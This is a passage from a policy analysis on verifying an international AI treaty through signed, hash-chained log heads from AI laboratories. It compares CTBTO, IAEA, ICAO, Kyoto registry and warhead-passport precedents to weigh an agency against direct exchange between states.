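That is manageable with two parties, but the test ban now has 188 signatories, according to the CTBTO's fact sheet (2026), and each would have to add its own channel at every station or rely on somebody else's. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996), Draelos of Sandia recommended public-key authentication for regimes with many parties, and its use at all critical stations. The main attraction is that all 188 governments can check a signature with the same public key but none can forge one with it, and the same is true of log heads.

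The cosignature retains part of Simmons's scheme. Neither the laboratory nor the agency alone can forge a head that requires both signatures.

A government that uses public keys still has to know that a key really belongs to the station. Crawford and Chadwick describe one way to establish this in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system operated by mutually distrusting parties*. They don't name the organisation they worked with, but it sounds very much like the CTBTO. It set out in 1999 to build a system for authenticating data from a worldwide network, with sensors in the air, the ground and the oceans.

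In their account, a team at the site watches the equipment generate its keys, then sends the public key to a management centre in a message that the team members sign. At the centre, at least *m* of the *n* authorised operators must approve the key before the system issues a certificate for it. No one may carry out a critical step alone. The designers wanted to build the *m*-out-of-*n* rule into the cryptography, but no practical way to do so existed for the signature method that several governments preferred, so the designers enforced the rule through procedure.

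When Crawford and Chadwick wrote, between a quarter and a third of the sites were sending signed data. Even users who understood the system disliked the work it required, and those who didn't understand it thought the work excessive. The CTBTO still teaches station staff how to generate keys and install certificates, most recently in a three-day course announced for April 2026 (*Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*).

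A treaty on AI would need something similar, because a witness starts from a list of logs and their public keys. Anyone who could quietly add a second key for a laboratory's log could sign a conflicting history with it, so it would be worth requiring several parties to approve every new key. Thirty logs would need far fewer ceremonies than 321 stations, some of which are on the sea floor or in Antarctica.

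### Thirty-six gigabytes a day

Signed frames travel to Vienna over the CTBTO's own communications network, which combines satellite, cellular, internet and land links. The network also carries data and reports to members. In 2025 it moved an average of 36 GB a day.

The contractor's target is 99.5 per cent availability for the links, but CTBTO reports 96.6 per cent for the year, equivalent to about 12 days of downtime per link. Most of the shortfall came from long power cuts and maintenance at certain sites, and availability was 99.6 per cent with those sites excluded. CTBTO's *International Data Centre* lists rodent damage to cables among the causes of lost transmissions.

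An agency can use these numbers to judge how suspicious to be when a log head fails to arrive. With the 30 logs and one head a minute assumed earlier, 3.4 per cent downtime would delay about 1,500 heads a day, and 0.4 per cent would delay about 170. The lower figure is probably more realistic, because data centres have better connections than remote islands. At either rate, a rule that treated each late head as a breach would produce false accusations every day. A late head does less damage than a lost seismic reading, since the next head covers the same entries.

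The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which store data locally until the International Data Centre in Vienna requests it. AI activity logs could be handled in the same way, with log heads sent every minute and entries kept on site until an inspector asks for them.

Each host state has to pay the running costs of its own auxiliary stations, and CTBTO admits that this has been a significant challenge in developing countries. Two stations in Indonesia and one in Kazakhstan came back into operation only in 2025, and the European Union and a few states help with upkeep. AI laboratories can afford a rack of hard drives, but a state with something to hide could let the drives fail and blame a lack of money. It would be safer for the agency to own and maintain a sealed mirror.

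### Every member gets the data, and every member judges

The test-ban treaty requires the secretariat to store all raw and processed data and to give every party "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to it. A small state with no monitoring equipment has the same right as the United States to the readings from Norilsk. The secretariat must also share the methods it uses to process the data. Signatories already have this access, although the treaty is not yet in force.

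The International Data Centre in Vienna does a good deal of analysis for its members. Computers issue a first list of events within an hour and improved lists after four and six hours. Human analysts review the results and publish a bulletin within two days. Detecting radioactive particles takes longer, because the wind has to carry them to a station first. Coxhead and Jepsen estimate that around 100 events a day may need a closer look.

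Under the treaty's protocol, the states make the final judgement on what an event was, and the centre's products do not prejudice that judgement. A member state can have the centre screen its data by the state's own criteria, or it can install its own software in Vienna. If a state asks the centre's experts to help identify the source of an event, the result counts as that state's product, though everyone may see it.

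States are expected to run national data centres so that they can reach a judgement. These centres are often at an earthquake institute or a radiation agency. Some only read the bulletins from Vienna, while others can repeat the full analysis from raw data. The centres also check the stations' signatures themselves. Crawford and Chadwick note that they can keep their own records of signature failures, which makes the failures harder to hide.

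Crawford and Chadwick explain all this by saying that no member would let the organisation speak for it on whether the data were true or what they proved. An accident like Chernobyl releases material that might look like the product of military activity, and a hostile government could exploit the confusion. States that judge the data themselves also avoid being bound by a secretariat's mistake.

The test-ban treaty also lets members use information from their own national technical means, such as satellites, and forbids them to interfere with one another's. AMC Insights found such non-interference clauses only in bilateral treaties and suggests that one would be new in a multilateral treaty on AI. The test-ban treaty appears to be a multilateral precedent that the dataset missed.

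All CTBTO signatories have the same right to the data, but some are less able to use it. The CTBTO has run a programme since 2022 to help every signatory do so, and 17 states have set up or revived a national centre since then. Log heads would be much easier to handle than seismograms, because one ordinary computer could check each day's 43,200 heads and its owner would not need the expertise required to distinguish an earthquake from a bomb.

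### From a camera to the IAEA's Board

The IAEA uses cameras and seals to monitor nuclear material in states that might want to divert it. A camera may point at a pond of spent reactor fuel, which should stay still for months at a time. The agency uses well over a thousand cameras, tens of thousands of seals and many unattended radiation detectors. Unlike the CTBTO, it generally owns the equipment, while the facility provides the space and electricity.

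A modern IAEA camera takes a picture every few minutes, then signs and encrypts it inside a tamper-resistant housing. The signature shows that the picture came from that camera, and the encryption stops anyone without the key from viewing it. An electronic seal uses a loop of optical fibre that runs through the lid of a container, and it records the time whenever somebody opens the loop. That record is a small activity log that the facility's operator can't edit.

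Inspectors collect some of this data when they visit. Many facilities also send it to the agency over an encrypted link, although states have sometimes disconnected the equipment. At headquarters, inspectors compare the footage with what the operator declared. If it shows a fuel cask moving on Tuesday, the operator should have declared a move for that day. IAEA's *Emerging technologies workshop artificial intelligence for nuclear verification* reports that AI already helps review the footage. An agency with access to billions of log entries would also have to use AI to review them.

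The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, forbids the agency to share what it learns, including pictures from nuclear plants, with any state, organisation or person. There are narrow exceptions for the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, and for staff who need the information for their work. The agency needs a country's consent to publish even a summary of that country's nuclear material.

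Unlike the CTBTO's secretariat, the IAEA's secretariat draws conclusions about each state's nuclear programme, roughly once a year. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that the secretariat combines what the state reports, what the agency collects at sites, and all other available information, including news and trade data. The Director General reports to the Board, which can find a state in breach and refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

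| | CTBTO | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the data | The station, run by its host state | The camera or electronic seal, usually owned by the agency |
| Who stores it | The centre in Vienna, and any member that wants a copy | The agency |
| Who sees the raw data | Every member | Agency staff who need it |
| Who judges | Each member for itself | The secretariat, then the Board |

### Applying the two patterns to logs

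None of the documents on either agency discusses log heads, so what follows is inference.

The CTBTO's way of sharing monitoring data suits log heads. The agency would forward each head to every party with the laboratory's original signature attached. It would also issue a short daily bulletin listing late heads, failed proofs and changed keys. Any government could repeat the checks. The parties would judge whether a failed proof came from fraud, a stolen key or a software fault, much as they judge the cause of a tremor today.

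Heads from 30 logs come to about 0.3 GB a day, so sending them to 188 governments would take about 57 GB a day. That is somewhat more than the CTBTO's whole network moves now, but little for an ordinary internet connection.

The agency would have no good reason to keep heads as secret as the IAEA keeps its pictures. If no one else held them, members could not tell whether the agency had lost or replaced one. A longer interval between heads, or the padding mentioned earlier, would hide most of what they reveal about a laboratory's pace.

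The CTBTO's pattern does not work for the log entries. Seismologists in any country can examine the raw waves and form an opinion about an explosion, but finding out whether a laboratory ran a forbidden experiment requires someone to read the log itself, not just its 32-byte root. No laboratory will open its log to 188 governments, so the IAEA's pattern seems to be the only realistic one for the entries. A small number of inspectors, bound to secrecy, would read a sample on site and report their conclusions.

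Members would then have to trust the inspectors' reports, as they do with nuclear material. Sharing log heads with members would reduce that dependence. An inspection report could name the head of the log the inspectors sampled, and each government could check whether it had received the same head at the time. If the heads matched, the government would know that the inspectors had examined the genuine log, though it would still have to trust their interpretation of it.

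### Passports and carbon units

Two other UN bodies have held digital records for states, and theirs look more like log heads than a seismogram does.

The chip in a modern passport contains the holder's details and a digital signature from the issuing state. A border officer's machine can check the signature only if it has that state's certificate, which authenticates the public key used in the check. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has run a directory of these certificates since 2007.

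A state that joins ICAO's Public Key Directory first hands over its root certificate in a formal ceremony. The state uses this root to issue its other certificates. It then uploads certificates for the keys that sign its passports, and lists of any certificates it has revoked. ICAO checks that each upload follows the international format and has a signature that traces back to the root. Border authorities everywhere can download the uploads that pass.

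For years, ICAO's directory had a separate section for certificates that broke the format, each listed with a code for the fault. ICAO published them because travellers were already carrying passports that depended on them. The issuing state was responsible for correcting its certificates, and each border authority decided what to accept in the meantime.

ICAO's role is close to that of a witness. It handles small signed objects, applies mechanical checks and never sees the personal data in anybody's passport. Like a witness, it also couldn't tell from the directory if a government had issued a correctly signed passport to a person who doesn't exist. A treaty could adopt the directory almost unchanged to distribute laboratories' public keys and announce which ones have been revoked.

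The UN climate secretariat in Bonn had more power over its records. Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised states with emission targets could trade units, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide. Each of these states kept an electronic registry of the units it held. From 2007 the registries had to submit every transfer to the secretariat's international transaction log. Before a transfer could go through, the log checked that the seller's registry held the units, that nobody had already used them, and that the state was eligible to trade.

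If a check failed, the log returned a code identifying the discrepancy, and the registry that had started the transfer had to cancel it. The secretariat received a record of the failure for the expert review of that country's compliance. If the registry completed the transfer anyway, the units did not count towards the country's target until it had corrected the problem.

The log also compared its records with each registry's at regular intervals. It compared the totals first, and the individual blocks of units only if the totals differed. Staff on both sides then traced the error by hand and corrected it. A hash tree makes the same search faster because one root replaces all the totals.

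An AI agency couldn't copy the veto. The transaction log approved a transfer before it happened, but a log head reaches a witness after the laboratory's agents have done the work, so refusing to sign can't stop that work. Kyoto's rule on disputed units suggests a way to give the refusal some force. The treaty could count all chip-hours logged after a refused head as undeclared until the laboratory had resolved the discrepancy. A laboratory running 10,000 chips would accumulate 240,000 undeclared chip-hours a day, which should give it a reason to resolve the discrepancy.

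In January 2011 thieves broke into accounts in several national registries of Europe's carbon market and transferred out allowances worth tens of millions of euros. The transfers followed the rules, so the automatic checks let them through.

### An inventory of chips

Krawec reviewed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes, looked for an AI counterpart to each, and judged whether it would be technically, institutionally and politically feasible in the near term. The main text discusses three in detail. Krawec rates the feasibility of a shared database of public information about AI development as high, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by AI companies is rated medium, and the physical inventory listing, which is the closest of the three to keeping logs, is rated low.

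A nuclear facility's listing itemises all its nuclear material, with the type, quantity, form and location of each item. The IAEA uses it to calculate whether any material is missing. Krawec's counterpart is a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, from chips and memory to cooling systems. Its rating is low because it would need a central body with the power to demand such reports, and none exists. Custody of log heads under a treaty would presumably get the same rating for the same reason.

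Hardware reports and log heads would work well together in the compute accounting that Scher and Thiergart describe. A hardware report would help establish how many chip-hours were available, and a log head would fix the declared use on the day, so that a laboratory couldn't adjust it later to fit. This would be the AI version of the IAEA's material balance, and it would follow Krawec's advice to compare overlapping streams of information instead of relying on one.

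The medium rating for voluntary reporting may matter more in the short run. Under the IAEA's voluntary scheme, states can report things that no agreement requires, and can report monthly or quarterly where the formal duty is annual. An AI company could likewise deposit log heads with an outside body voluntarily, years before any treaty, and would reveal very little. If a treaty came into force in 2030 and inspectors asked about work done in 2027, only a company that had deposited its log heads at the time could prove that it had not rewritten its log since.

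## What would an agency add if states can exchange heads directly?

Two rival governments could send each other every log head without an agency. The laboratory signs each head, so a copy received directly from the other government is as good as one from the agency. The heads would also be easy to store, since the 30 logs assumed earlier produce only 110 GB of them a year. An agency takes years to negotiate and costs money every year after that, so it should provide something that direct exchange doesn't.

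### Warhead passports

The closest thing to a working example of direct exchange concerns nuclear warheads. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes how the United States and Russia could track each other's warheads without learning where most of them are.

Each warhead gets a "passport", a chain of records covering everything that happens to it. When a crew moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, the country that owns it fills in a record with fields such as the time, place and operation. It then builds a small hash tree over these fields and sends the root to the other country. Each record also contains the root of the warhead's previous record, so nobody can change an old record without breaking the chain.

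Each root comes with a short mathematical proof that the hidden record obeys the treaty's rules, for instance that a train journey took a permitted length of time. Producing a proof takes about 37 minutes on a rented server, and checking one takes about a fortieth of a second. At agreed intervals, each country picks some of the other's roots and asks to see particular fields, which the owner reveals with an inclusion proof.

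At 10,000 updates a day for 30 years, the stored data comes to about 22.3 GB. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, where the project began, demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

The design doesn't involve an agency. The two countries don't have to agree on a hash function, because each hash consists of an American SHA-256 hash followed by one from the Russian standard, GOST, and a forger would have to break both. An American–Chinese treaty on AI could pair SHA-256 with a Chinese function. Log heads require a much simpler system than warhead passports do, so if two nuclear powers could run this one, two AI powers could surely exchange log heads.

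### A hash in the newspaper

A laboratory can also do without a partner by publishing its heads in print. Surety, a company founded by the researchers Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, has sold such a service to businesses that need to prove a document's age.

Surety's *Our Technology* describes how the company timestamps documents. The customer's computer hashes the document and sends Surety only the hash. Surety combines the hashes it receives into Merkle trees, links the results in a chain, and publishes a summary hash in *The New York Times* every week. To prove the document's age later, the customer needs the certificate that Surety issued and the newspaper issue with the matching summary hash. Libraries worldwide keep the paper, so the proof would still work if the company closed. Surety can't backdate anything after publication, because it would have to alter the copies in all those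 libraries.

An AI laboratory could print its latest root in the same way. A SHA-256 root is 64 characters, and one root could cover all 30 logs. A weekly notice would leave up to a week of entries open to rewriting, and a public website could shorten that to a minute. Every reader would see the same root, which would make a split view much harder to maintain.

Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, apply the idea to a state's military secrets. Their example is North Korea, which has good reason not to give the United States a list of its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations. It could instead publish the root of a tree with one entry for each of the 151,200 points on a grid covering the country. Most entries would record that nothing is there. The North Korean delegation could bring its whole declaration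 to the talks as this root, a single hash written on a piece of paper. If American analysts suspected a site, they could name its coordinates, and North Korea could open that one entry to show whether it had declared the site.

Philippe and colleagues also put a random number from an outside party into each record. A hash printed in a newspaper shows that the record is no newer than the newspaper, and the random number shows that the record is no older than the number. Rival laboratories could get both limits with little extra effort by logging each other's heads, an extension of the idea that the escrow paper does not propose. If an American laboratory logged a Chinese head from 9:00, every later entry in the American log must have been added after 9:00. Once the Chinese laboratory logged the next American head, the American laboratory could no longer change those entries unnoticed.

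Logs can therefore be protected against rewriting without an agency. But a newspaper prints a root without checking it. A root that doesn't continue from last week's looks like any other, so somebody has to ask for the consistency proof and complain if it doesn't come. Surety's customers check because they need their own documents to withstand a challenge. Two rival governments would also check, but in a treaty with dozens of members, each might assume that another was doing it.

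### Counting the links

The usual argument for a central body is that it simplifies coordination. If each of n states exchanges heads with every other, the treaty needs n(n − 1)/2 links, because each state has n − 1 partners and each link serves two states. Connecting every state to a hub takes only n links. For each direct link, two governments have to exchange public keys in a way both trust, agree on when a head counts as late, and name somebody to call when a key is stolen.

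The formula overstates the number of direct links, because most states have no laboratory that the treaty would cover, and two states without logs have no heads to exchange. If only k of the n states host logs, the number falls to n(n − 1)/2 − (n − k)(n − k − 1)/2.

| Parties | Direct links if every party hosts logs | Direct links if two parties host logs | Links through a hub |
|---|---|---|---|
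| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 45 | 17 | 10 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 97 | 50 |

Two states need one link to exchange heads directly, but two to go through an agency. With 50 states that all host logs, an agency would cut the number of links from 1,225 to 50. If only the United States and China host logs, it would cut the number by about half, from 97 to 50. Without an agency, each of those two would have to run 49 links, which is not much for a government with embassies in most capitals.

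Another drawback of direct exchange among many states is that the 49 governments that receive a laboratory's heads must compare them to rule out a split view. A chain of 48 comparisons is enough if every government in the chain is honest, because if A's head matches B's and B's matches C's, then A's matches C's. A hub replaces the chain with one list that everyone reads.

A public website would do that too, with only one link per state. The number of links is therefore a reason to have one place to post heads, but it has little bearing on whether an international staff should run it. The website's weak point is the list of keys. Somebody has to decide which key belongs to which laboratory and what happens when a laboratory wants to replace one, and rival states are unlikely to trust a website administrator in one of their capitals with those decisions.

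In the warhead system, much of the work of adding parties lies outside the cryptography. Perry and Zhukov leave a version for many parties to future work, and first want to study the warhead databases and cryptographic standards of countries such as China and India. Their way of handling hash functions would also become clumsy with more parties. If ten states each insisted on their own 32-byte function, every hash would be 320 bytes long. Negotiators would have to agree on one or two functions, and some body would have to be able to replace them later.

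### States with no laboratory of their own

Almost any state can keep its own log heads, because they need very little storage and computing. Few states would therefore need an agency to keep them on their behalf.

A small state would have more trouble getting the heads. Under a private arrangement between Washington and Beijing, neither would have to give them to Kenya, and if the two had a dispute, Kenya would see each government present its own file. The treaty could fix this by giving every party the same right to the heads, as the test-ban treaty does for seismic data, or by requiring laboratories to publish them, which would cost less than an agency.

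Keeping the heads for 30 years is harder than keeping them for one. They would still take up only 3.3 TB, but ministries merge, governments fall, and people forget what old drives contain. An agency would have a budget and a legal duty to maintain the archive. But a treaty could instead send a copy of every head to a dozen national libraries. Libraries are good at long-term storage, and Surety relies on them for it.

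Small states depend on an agency much more when somebody has to read the log entries. The United States might get inspectors into a Chinese laboratory by letting Chinese inspectors into an American one. A state with no laboratory has no access to offer in return, so it would have to rely on what the two powers chose to tell it, or on inspectors who work for all the parties. This is a good argument for an international inspectorate, but it doesn't show that the inspectorate must also keep the heads, although inspectors would want a copy they could trust.

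### Evidence for somebody else

Much of the case for an agency depends on who has to believe the evidence. Gustavus Simmons, the Sandia mathematician who worked on seismic stations, addressed this question at a cryptography conference in 1987. His paper, *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes*, considers what a monitoring country intends to do when it detects a violation.

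A government may plan to respond to a violation alone, as the United States did in 1962 when it resumed atmospheric nuclear tests after the Soviet Union had broken a joint moratorium the year before. Such a government has to convince only itself that a violation occurred. It doesn't matter whether the monitoring system would have let its own analysts forge the data, because they know they didn't.

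Simmons argues that the monitor must be unable to forge the data if it wants the United Nations or NATO to act. With the shared secret keys described earlier, the host could dismiss any incriminating message as the monitor's forgery, and the monitor couldn't prove otherwise. Simmons adds that even in a good system, the arbiter can certify only that the sender could have produced the message under the agreed rules, not that the sender did.

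The signatures on log heads can be checked without a shared key. If China presented two conflicting heads signed by the United States, a judge in Brazil could check the signatures without asking any agency.

But Simmons also noticed that a host can escape blame for an incriminating message by making its own key public, since anybody could then have signed the message. The chained channels described earlier prevent this.

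A laboratory could also disown a head that two states exchanged directly by claiming that its key was stolen. Suppose China produces an American head received in April that contradicts the laboratory's current log. The laboratory replies that thieves stole its key in May and that China must have forged the head in June. China knows when the head arrived but can't prove it to Brazil. An agency's cosignature from April would prove the date, provided Brazil trusted the agency and its key. So would an April newspaper containing a hash of the heads that China had received, or a receipt signed by the American government at the time. The evidence needs a date that China couldn't have faked later, and an agency is one of several ways to get it.

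A head that never arrives causes a worse dispute, because no signature can prove that nothing was sent. If China complains that American heads stopped on 3 June, the United States can answer that it sent them and that a Chinese server threw them away. Signed receipts wouldn't settle this, because the two sides could then argue about whether China refused to sign. If the heads were posted on a public website, everyone could see the gap. An agency could also test the connection, telephone the laboratory and report what it found. That report would be a judgement, as would any report on whether a key was really stolen, so it would be only as credible as whoever wrote it.

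*Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (Omura, 1990) describes Simmons's system, in which seismometers sign their data and send it to both the United States and the Soviet Union, and perhaps also to a United Nations site. Both superpowers could check the signatures without the United Nations copy, which would be used to persuade everyone else.

### What negotiators have chosen

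*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an Uppsala University brief by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, argues that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Its dataset covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Institutional inspectors, who work for an existing organisation or one that the treaty creates, carry out 47.4 per cent of the mechanisms in the multilateral treaties and 4.9 per cent in the bilateral ones. In 95 per cent of the bilateral mechanisms, the parties inspect each other.

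The percentages fit 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones, for a total of 99. If those are the real counts, the finding that institutional inspectors use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often rests on about 21 cases. Several of these probably come from the same treaty and so were not separate decisions. The difference between 47 and 5 per cent is still too large to be due to chance alone, and it makes sense because the number of links grows quickly with the number of parties.

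These figures record what states agreed to, not how well it worked. The brief doesn't report how often each kind of inspector caught cheating, or whether the accused state accepted the finding. The claim about neutrality is plausible, but the percentages don't test it. States may have chosen agencies because mutual inspection among 100 members was impractical, regardless of whether they expected the agency's findings to be accepted. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms had no institutional inspectors.

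The case for an agency depends largely on whether an AI treaty is multilateral or bilateral. Andersson Sundén and colleagues assume a multilateral treaty and recommend a new organisation for it. But a treaty on automated AI research could easily start as a deal between the United States and China, and the record of such deals suggests that two states can manage without an agency. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

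The brief also contains a better argument for an agency than the one based on its percentages. Many treaties let a member demand a special inspection of another, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues say states have tended not to use this right when a great power backs the suspect. They propose that certain computing anomalies should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation.

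A consistency proof between log heads either passes or fails, so an agency's rules could require it to announce any failure once the laboratory's time to correct an innocent error had run out. With direct exchange, the government that received the bad head would have to decide whether to speak up. A small state might keep quiet out of fear, or a large one in return for a trade concession, and the other parties would never find out. Mandatory announcement looks like the most useful thing an agency could add to a treaty with many members, although it assumes that the staff would follow the rule when the laboratory belonged to a powerful member.

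### When the rivals stop talking

Direct exchange lasts only as long as both sides are willing to deal with each other. In February 2023, Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, and stopped sending the required notifications about missiles and bombers. The United States stopped sending its own in June. That November, Russia withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test-ban treaty, but it remained a signatory and said it would keep its monitoring stations running.

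The two cases suggest that a state can fall out with its main rival and keep sending data to an international body. The evidence is limited, though, because Russia gave up less by continuing to send seismic data, which reveals much less about its forces than inspections of its missile bases do.

An interruption in the exchange of heads does lasting damage to a log's reliability. If direct exchange stops in January and resumes in July, the laboratory can rewrite those six months of entries undetected before it resumes. If an agency had kept receiving heads every minute during the interruption, the laboratory could have changed only the last minute's entries undetected. Continuing to publish the heads would give the same protection, as long as nobody ordered the laboratory to stop.

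With an agency, however, a state that stopped sending data would be breaking a legal promise to every party, including its friends, rather than offending a single rival that may have stopped sending its own. Some states would still stop, as the disconnected IAEA equipment mentioned earlier shows.

Somebody must also be available to hear explanations. Perry and Zhukov give the example of a Russian train carrying a warhead that is delayed 24 hours by a blizzard, so the journey exceeds the treaty's limit. Russia can't produce the usual proof, so it marks the record as an exception and explains the delay. The United States either accepts the explanation or takes it to a commission of the two countries. If that commission has stopped meeting, the delay stays on record as a possible violation, whereas an agency with a duty officer could at least check the weather report.

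### Knowing is not the same as responding

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, favours an "IAEA for AI" but doubts that it could prevent a crisis. His *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the bombing of Iran, argues that such a body needs access to the relevant sites and a reputation for sticking to the facts. The IAEA arguably had both to a large extent. Hardly anybody disputed its main conclusions about Iran, but that did not prevent the bombing.

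This is a serious objection to any claim that a credible finding will bring the parties together. It matters less when choosing between an agency and direct exchange, because a government that finds a broken chain in a rival's log faces the same decision whoever delivered the heads. Simmons's distinction still applies. The agency's word is of some use to a state that needs allies for sanctions, though the case of Iran suggests that it shouldn't expect too much, and of little use to a state that would respond alone.

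Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium enrichment, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. The AI example is a company that quietly disables an important safety feature because it slows automated research. A log might do better than a nuclear inspector here. If the system logs every change to its safety settings, the head stops the company from deleting that entry later, and an inspector can find it. The entry would not show whether the company meant to break the treaty or was fixing a fault, and governments would argue about that as they argued about Iran's intentions.

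An agency's usefulness also depends on how quickly a state could finish a forbidden project. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, which left time for diplomacy if it changed course. Brundage thinks the equivalent for AI could conceivably be hours, minutes or even seconds for some specific but important change, though the most dangerous activities may take months. The hour's grace suggested earlier for a missing head would do no harm if a forbidden project takes half a year. If the project takes an afternoon, the agency's notice may reach 50 governments after the work is finished, but a direct line would have warned the rival at most an hour earlier.

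## What access must the monitored state and the seat state give?

An agency that keeps log heads depends on two governments. A treaty has to require the monitored state, where the logged laboratory is located, to let log heads leave the building and inspectors enter it. The treaty also has to bar the seat state, where the agency has its headquarters and servers, from searching the archive or cutting off its power.

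### Four levels of access to a laboratory

The right to receive log heads is the easiest for a monitored state to grant. A treaty could give the agency only that right, or it could add access to the equipment, the log entries and the site.

| Access to | What the monitored state has to allow | What the agency can then find out | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | An open line to the agency and a procedure for registering keys | Whether anyone has rewritten the log since the last head | Entries that were false from the start |
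| Equipment | Tests and seals on the machines that write and sign the log | Whether the entries come from the declared machines | Work on other machines |
| Entries | Disclosure, with an inclusion proof, of any entry the agency picks | What the laboratory recorded about a given job | A plausible but false description |
| Site | Entry to the building, counts of chips, re-runs of work, interviews | Whether the log fits what is in the building | Work at an undeclared site |

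Heads alone can't show that a record is true. Suppose a laboratory uses 300,000 chip-hours on a forbidden training run and logs them as answering customers' questions. The entry is false from the start, so the laboratory never needs to alter it. Every later head covers it, and every consistency proof passes. The agency can prove only that the laboratory made the entry.

Access to the equipment makes it harder for a laboratory to misreport its chip-hours. If inspectors have tested and sealed the device that counts them, the laboratory can't enter a figure of its own, though the device measures only the chips connected to it. The treaty would have to let the agency examine the device's software and replace the device when it fails.

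To call up an entry, the agency would give its number, and the laboratory would have to show the entry and its inclusion proof by a deadline. As with re-runs, the agency should choose the entry only after it has received the head. The treaty can't exempt any category of entry, because forbidden work would soon be logged under that category. But the treaty could let the laboratory hide part of an entry. If each entry is itself a small hash tree, like the records in the warhead passports, the laboratory can reveal the type of job and the chip-hours while keeping the code hidden.

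The surest way to find machines missing from the logs is to visit the laboratory and count its chips. If a laboratory declares 10,000 chips but has 12,000, the extra 2,000 can do 1.44 million chip-hours of unlogged work a month.

Visits are also weak without logs, because an inspector can count the chips in a data centre but can't see what they computed last month. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by the access they need. They think data centre inspections could detect forbidden training only if the chips keep activity logs in some form.

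Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which a state believes that the openness needed to show its compliance makes it less safe. A head reveals almost nothing, while a log entry may reveal a research method and a visit lets foreigners see the whole installation. States will therefore agree to share heads long before they agree to the rest, and negotiators in a hurry may be tempted to accept heads alone as sufficient verification.

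### What nuclear inspectors may demand

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which sets rules for visits and lets the agency examine a facility's records, check its instruments and take its own measurements. The agency may also install its own cameras and seals if the state has agreed to them in a supplementary document.

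On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to "strategic points" that both sides have agreed on. They give at least 24 hours' notice for plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium, and a week for most others. The agency may also make some routine visits at random, without notice.

The agreement also limits how much inspecting the agency may do. For a plant with more than five kilograms of plutonium, the maximum is 30√E inspector-days a year or 450, whichever is larger, where E is the larger of the plant's stock and annual throughput in kilograms. A plant with 400 kg can receive up to 600 inspector-days, and one with 1,600 kg up to 1,200. A limit on requests for log entries wouldn't need to grow with the log, because the 3,000 random requests suggested earlier work equally well for a million entries or 40 billion if the same share is missing. Laboratories might accept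 a fixed number of requests more readily than an unlimited right to request entries.

The same agreement has a good precedent for handling log entries that may not leave the building. If a state regards some design information as particularly sensitive, the agency has to read it on the state's premises. The state need not send it to Vienna, as long as the agency can read it again later. A treaty on AI could use almost the same words for log entries.

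The IAEA's older rules, from 1965, contain an even closer match for the sealed mirror, the agency-owned store of entries on the laboratory's site. A state could put raw uranium into sealed storage and get a lighter regime in return. It agreed on the sealing method with the agency, reported twice a year, accepted one routine inspection a year, and told the agency before taking anything out.

The standard agreement is weakest when the agency suspects something outside the agreed points. The agency may call for a special inspection, but it gets access to new places only "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the agency's Board can declare the matter urgent and call on the state to act. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

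The Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors wider rights in states that accept it, and 144 states had one in force at the end of 2025. Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting there. They can ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country, although a state that cannot admit them may offer a nearby location instead. The state can also ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or information useful to bomb-makers, but the agency must still be able to confirm that nothing undeclared is going on.

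The protocol's clause on communications is a model for logs. It requires the state to "permit and protect" the agency's communications, including automatic transmissions from its devices, and lets the agency use satellite links that the country does not otherwise have. Sending a 7 KB head every minute takes less than one kilobit a second, which a satellite phone can carry. An agency with its own satellite terminal on the roof would not depend on the monitored state's network.

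Under the protocol, the agency shall not "mechanistically or systematically" check the extra information that states provide. States understandably wanted to avoid constant intrusion. For logs, though, mechanical checking is an advantage, because a laboratory chosen at random has no reason to feel accused. A treaty that copied this rule would force the agency to give a reason for each request, which would make every request look like an accusation.

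### Inspections at short notice

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives each member the much stronger right to demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote.

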